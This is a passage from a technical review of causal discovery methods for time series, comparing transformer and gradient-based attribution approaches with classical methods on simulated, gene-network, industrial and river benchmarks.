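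Graphs are much harder to recover when the process changes over time. Wang and colleagues divided a recording into segments, each with its own random graph. With a million steps and linear dynamics, F1 was 0.79 for two segments, 0.50 for five and 0.25 for ten. The transformer still beat the other methods, most of which fit a single graph to the whole recording and so can't match several different ones. But with ten segments it made 43 errors on average, more than the roughly 28 that would result from predicting no edges at all. The transformer needed much less data when only a small part of the graph changed between segments, which is probably more realistic.

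### Hidden variables

F1 also falls as the simulator hides more variables:

| Hidden variables | Transformer | VAR-LiNGAM | DYNOTEARS | PCMCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.34 |

The transformer's decline comes from the rule of three parents per target, which makes it draw 30 arrows however few true ones remain.

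PCMCI's errors give a better estimate of how many false dependences the hidden variables created. At its 5% significance level, it should produce about 24 false arrows regardless of which variables are hidden. With three, five and ten hidden variables, it reported 31, 35 and 53 false arrows and missed no true ones, so the hidden variables probably caused roughly 7, 11 and 28 of the false arrows. These dependences must have been fairly weak, because DYNOTEARS reported no false arrows.

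Real hidden causes may do more harm, because they often change slowly, whereas Wang and colleagues gave their hidden variables no memory.

### Small systems and the graph with every arrow

Lorenz-96, the simplified atmospheric model, arranges its variables in a ring. Each one follows

dxᵢ/dt = (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₂)·xᵢ₋₁ − xᵢ + F,

so it has four parents including itself. Raising the constant F makes the system more chaotic. *A Gradient-based Causal Discovery Framework with Applications to Complex Industrial Processes* reports results for 40 variables and 1,000 steps. Its method, GCD, reached an AUPRC of 1.000 at F = 10 and F = 20, and 0.975 at F = 40, where guessing would give 0.10. The separate networks of Tank and colleagues, with their first-layer penalty, scored 0.992, 0.978 and 0.943, so this benchmark leaves little room to tell good methods apart.

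Kong and colleagues tested CausalFormer on a Lorenz-96 system with 10 variables and on small simulated graphs. A useful comparison for such dense graphs is one that contains every possible arrow. It has a recall of 1, and its precision is the share of candidates that are real. The last column assumes that each series also drives itself, as the description of the experiments implies:

| Data | CausalFormer F1 | Best other method | Every possible arrow |
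|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond, 4 series | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Mediator, 3 series | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Two causes of one target, 3 series | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| One cause of two targets, 3 series | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Lorenz-96, 10 series | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

CausalFormer matches or beats the other methods everywhere, but on the mediator graph it does worse than drawing all nine arrows. Its delays are also less accurate than those of Nauta and colleagues' method, with a share of 0.46 to 0.74 correct on the small graphs, compared with 0.92 to 1.00. Kong and colleagues attribute this to CausalFormer treating the whole time window equally, whereas some competitors penalize longer delays.

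The Lorenz-96 results also show that a method can rank links well but produce a much less accurate graph. In Kong and colleagues' test, Tank and colleagues' method came second with a graph F1 of 0.64. Zhou and colleagues tested the same method on another 10-variable version, with F = 40, and measured an AUPRC of 0.968 for its ranking. The recordings and settings differed, but a ranking that good should allow a much better graph, so the choice of threshold or penalty probably explains part of the gap.

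On simulated brain-scan signals, which Kong and colleagues describe as real data, CausalFormer scored 0.66 and the best competitor 0.61. They also tried simpler ways of reading the same kind of network, which gave F1 scores of 0.44 using attention and kernel weights, 0.50 using gradients alone and 0.54 using relevance alone. Combining relevance with gradients therefore seems to help, despite the risks of the sign filter described earlier. The comparison between gradients and relevance is less conclusive because the gradient score varied by 0.17 between networks, and the figure published as the variation for relevance is the same as its mean.

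### Plain and penalized networks

Zhou and colleagues measured how much the Jacobian penalty improves the graph by training the same network with and without it. These figures use the squared penalty:

| Data and network | AUPRC without penalty | AUPRC with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, 100 variables, shallow network | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Simulated brain scan, shallow network | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| Lorenz-96, deep network | 0.96 | 0.99 |
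| Lorenz-96 at F = 40, LSTM | 0.54 | 0.93 |

The recordings in the linear and Lorenz-96 tests had at most 600 steps, so the networks could easily fit noise. On Lorenz-96 at F = 40, the penalty raised the training error from 0.005 to 0.020 but lowered the test error from 0.109 to 0.083. So without the penalty, the network had learned dependences that existed only in the training sample, and these appeared as sensitivities.

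The squared penalty doesn't set any sensitivities to zero, so its benefit here comes from limiting overfitting. This is consistent with Sultan and Ombao's results without a sparsity penalty. The L1 version did slightly better on the linear data, with an AUPRC of 1.000 for the lag-resolved graph, compared with 0.950 for the squared penalty.

Adding residual layers improved the graphs on Lorenz-96 but worsened them on the brain-scan data, where the penalized AUPRC fell from 0.75 with no residual layers to 0.33 with five. Someone with real recordings would not know whether extra layers would help, although forecasting error on held-out data would give some indication.

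### Gene networks and industrial plants

DREAM4 is a set of five simulated gene networks with 100 genes each. Each network comes with ten recordings of 21 points, and only about 2% of the possible arrows are real. GCD had the highest AUROC on all five networks, from 0.63 to 0.78. Its AUPRC was between 0.07 and 0.14, about three to seven times the score expected from guessing. Even at 0.14, only about one reported arrow in seven is real, averaged over recall levels.

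Zhou and colleagues report a higher AUPRC of 0.253 on DREAM4 for their squared penalty, though the two evaluations may differ. On the related DREAM3 networks, their method's AUROC ranged from 0.56 to 0.68. They blame the small number of observations, which lets the networks overfit. Gradients can't make up for that shortage, because a network with 100 inputs per lag can fit 210 data points about equally well in many ways.

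Results on industrial data vary even more. On the simulated chemical plant with 31 variables, GCD's precision and recall imply that it drew 23 arrows, 8 of them correct, and missed 20 true ones. Its F1 of 0.31 was the best of any method tested, but it made 35 errors (15 wrong arrows and 20 missed ones), while an empty graph would make 28.

For a food-processing plant with 17 sensors, GCD found 59 of the 83 true arrows and added 89 false ones, for an F1 of 0.51. Drawing every possible arrow would have scored about 0.45, so the improvement is modest, despite more than 23,000 data points. GCD did better on an oil-refinery column with 8 variables, where it found 17 of the 20 true arrows and added three false ones, for an F1 of 0.85. Drawing every possible arrow there would have scored about 0.48.

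### CausalTime

CausalTime, which Yuxiao Cheng and colleagues introduced in 2023, tries to combine realistic data with a known graph. They fitted neural networks to recordings of air quality, traffic and medical measurements, chose a graph for each, and generated new series from the fitted networks. Several gradient methods have published scores on it:

| Method | Air quality AUROC / AUPRC | Traffic AUROC / AUPRC | Medical AUROC / AUPRC |
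|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, squared penalty | 0.93 / 0.78 | 0.73 / 0.59 | 0.75 / 0.73 |
| GCD | 0.87 / 0.73 | 0.77 / 0.64 | 0.92 / 0.90 |
| Transformer | 0.87 / 0.70 | 0.70 / 0.57 | 0.72 / 0.65 |
| Two-layer network | 0.91 / 0.75 | 0.63 / 0.48 | 0.87 / 0.83 |
| Linear structural autoregression | 0.62 / 0.79 | 0.63 / 0.58 | 0.71 / 0.68 |
| PCMCI | 0.53 / 0.67 | 0.54 / 0.35 | 0.70 / 0.51 |

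The transformer and the two-layer network both come from Wang and colleagues. The transformer had a single layer and a single attention head, took all the variables at one time step as one input vector, and used a sparsity penalty on its gradients. It was a different model from the transformer in their simulations. The plain two-layer network still beat it on two of the three datasets. This evidence therefore favors reading gradients from a small, penalized network, but we can infer little from it about large transformers trained only to forecast.

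The ranking of the methods also depends on the metric. On every dataset, the linear autoregression has a lower AUROC than the transformer but a higher AUPRC, so its top-ranked arrows were more often right. Someone who planned to draw only a few arrows might reasonably prefer it.

Zhou et al. and the GCD study both treat 0.5 as the baseline for all the scores. Random guessing gives an AUROC of about 0.5, but its AUPRC is about the share of possible arrows that are real. On the air-quality data, a classical Granger test had an AUPRC of 0.63 with an AUROC of 0.45, which suggests that real arrows are common there, so an AUPRC of 0.70 may be little better than guessing.

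Cheng and colleagues took the reference graph either from prior knowledge, such as the locations of measuring stations, or from an analysis of which inputs mattered most to the fitted network. They then generated new data from the chosen graph, so it is correct for those data in either case. But when the graph came from an importance analysis, the test is partly circular, because an attribution method had already selected the arrows. The benchmark may therefore contain few of the causes that attribution tends to miss, such as gates and saturated inputs. If so, a good score would overstate how well the same methods work on the original air, traffic or hospital data.

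### Pretrained forecasters

Training a network for every dataset takes time and data, so Wang and colleagues also tried Chronos-2, a forecaster pretrained on many series. They tested it on three linear datasets that it had not been trained on. Its forecasts were good but not perfect, and its graphs were worse than those of a network trained on the data. Fine-tuning only the normalization layers and a new layer that labels each variable improved both the forecasts and the graphs.

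Even random labels, with no fine-tuning, gave more accurate graphs, probably because the labels help the model distinguish the series. Wang and colleagues conclude that such models can serve as noisy discovery tools but may not yet be practical for real applications.

Chronos-2 also predicts 16 steps at a time, so in the three-variable chain its sensitivities would show a false direct arrow from X1 to X3 unless one used only the first predicted step. The best forecast of X3 one step ahead is 0.5·X2, using the latest value of X2. Two steps ahead, it is 0.4·X1, because the X2 value that X3 depends on has not occurred yet.

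A different approach is to train a network to output graphs directly. Kougioulis, Gkorgkolis and colleagues (2026), in *Large Causal Models for Temporal Causal Discovery*, trained such a network on 275,000 examples of time series paired with their graphs, for systems of up to 12 variables. Given a new dataset, the network returns a probability for each lagged arrow in a single pass, so it needs neither a forecaster nor an attribution score.

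The model's accuracy depends on how closely new data resemble its training examples. The 12-million-parameter version reached AUROCs of 0.996 and 0.909 on two collections of simulated systems, but only 0.773 on data from the simulator that Wang and colleagues used. When Kougioulis and colleagues replaced a fifth of the purely synthetic training examples with series from simulators fitted to real recordings, AUROC rose from 0.874 to 0.960 on brain-scan simulations and from 0.938 to 0.982 on climate data.

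### What simulated data give away

Simulated data can contain clues that real data lack. In 2021, Alexander Reisach and colleagues showed that in many simulated systems, a variable's variance tends to increase with its position in the causal order. Suppose every noise term has variance 1 and every coefficient is 0.5. A variable without parents has variance 1. A variable with three independent parents of that kind has variance 1.75, and one with three independent parents of the second kind has variance of about 2.3. Sorting the variables by variance would then recover their order without analysis of causes. If the units were arbitrary, as they are in most real datasets, this clue would disappear.

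Differences in variance are a less useful clue in time series, because time already fixes the direction of lagged arrows, but they can still reveal which variables have no parents. Wang and colleagues removed these differences by standardizing every series before training the transformer. They also varied the noise between variables. When the noise differed most, DYNOTEARS's score fell from 0.95 to 0.88, while the transformer stayed at 0.95 and VAR-LiNGAM reached 1.00. The transformer's score was the same for every type of noise, as one would expect when the rule of three parents causes all the errors.

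Knowing the true graph can also influence which settings researchers choose. Kong and colleagues used a penalty of 10⁻⁴ for the diamond and mediator graphs but 10⁻¹⁰ for the other two small graphs, because those have fewer arrows between different series. Nobody could make that choice for an unknown graph. Lorenz-96 is also easy to tune for, since every variable obeys the same equation and has exactly four parents. A rule that keeps four arrows per target therefore always keeps the right number.

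Simulations are still the only way to test one assumption at a time. A more demanding simulation would draw the number of parents from a wide range, make the hidden variables depend on their own past values and standardize the data for every method. It would also choose each method's settings on separate systems before the test.

### Real measurements

For some real systems, the causal graph is known from other evidence. CausalRivers, a benchmark that Gideon Stein and colleagues released in 2025, contains river flow measured every 15 minutes at 666 stations in eastern Germany and 494 in Bavaria. Water runs downstream, so a map of the rivers gives most of the graph. Rain that falls on neighboring rivers is a common cause with memory, and it reaches the stations after different delays, so a forecaster's attribution map can be expected to show false arrows. Neither Wang and colleagues nor the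 GCD study reports results on CausalRivers.

Without a known graph, researchers can only judge whether the inferred arrows look plausible. Kong and colleagues applied CausalFormer to sea surface temperatures at 260 points in the North Atlantic and found that the arrows broadly followed the ocean currents. This is weak evidence because each series had only 97 time steps, so even a linear model with one lag would have more coefficients per target than data points. Neighboring points also have similar temperatures, so many different graphs could have looked reasonable.

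Gene-silencing experiments provide a stronger test, since researchers can switch off a gene and see which others respond. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) uses such experiments to check graphs from Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in about 30 million individual cells. The main dataset covers more than 640,000 cells and 2,024 silenced genes. For each silenced gene, Kendiukhov used the attention weights between it and the other genes to predict which would change.

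The attention weights had an AUROC of 0.70, no better than a simple correlation between the genes. Ranking the responding genes by average activity, variance or how often they went undetected gave AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.88. These rankings ignore which gene the experimenters silenced, so they contain no information about particular arrows in the graph. They succeed because some genes are much more likely than others to show a change. A model that combined the three features reached 0.895, and adding attention lowered this by 0.0004.

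In another cell type, attention scored 0.75 and correlation 0.66, but the variance of each gene alone scored 0.87, so attention's lead over correlation is weak evidence of real regulatory knowledge. Kendiukhov also disabled the 50 attention heads whose weights best matched known gene regulation, and the predictions hardly changed. Disabling 20 random heads did slightly more damage.

These results don't show that gradients would fail, because they only test attention. Earlier sections gave other reasons to distrust attention in deep networks. The data also have no time order, unlike the data a forecaster uses. Kendiukhov acknowledges that silencing a gene also has indirect effects, so even a perfect map of direct causes would not predict every response.

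The same baseline would be easy to add to tests of sequence models. It would rank arrows using only how much each source varies and how predictable each target is, ignoring how the two are related. If attribution scores did no better than this baseline, a high AUROC would not be evidence that they had identified particular causes.
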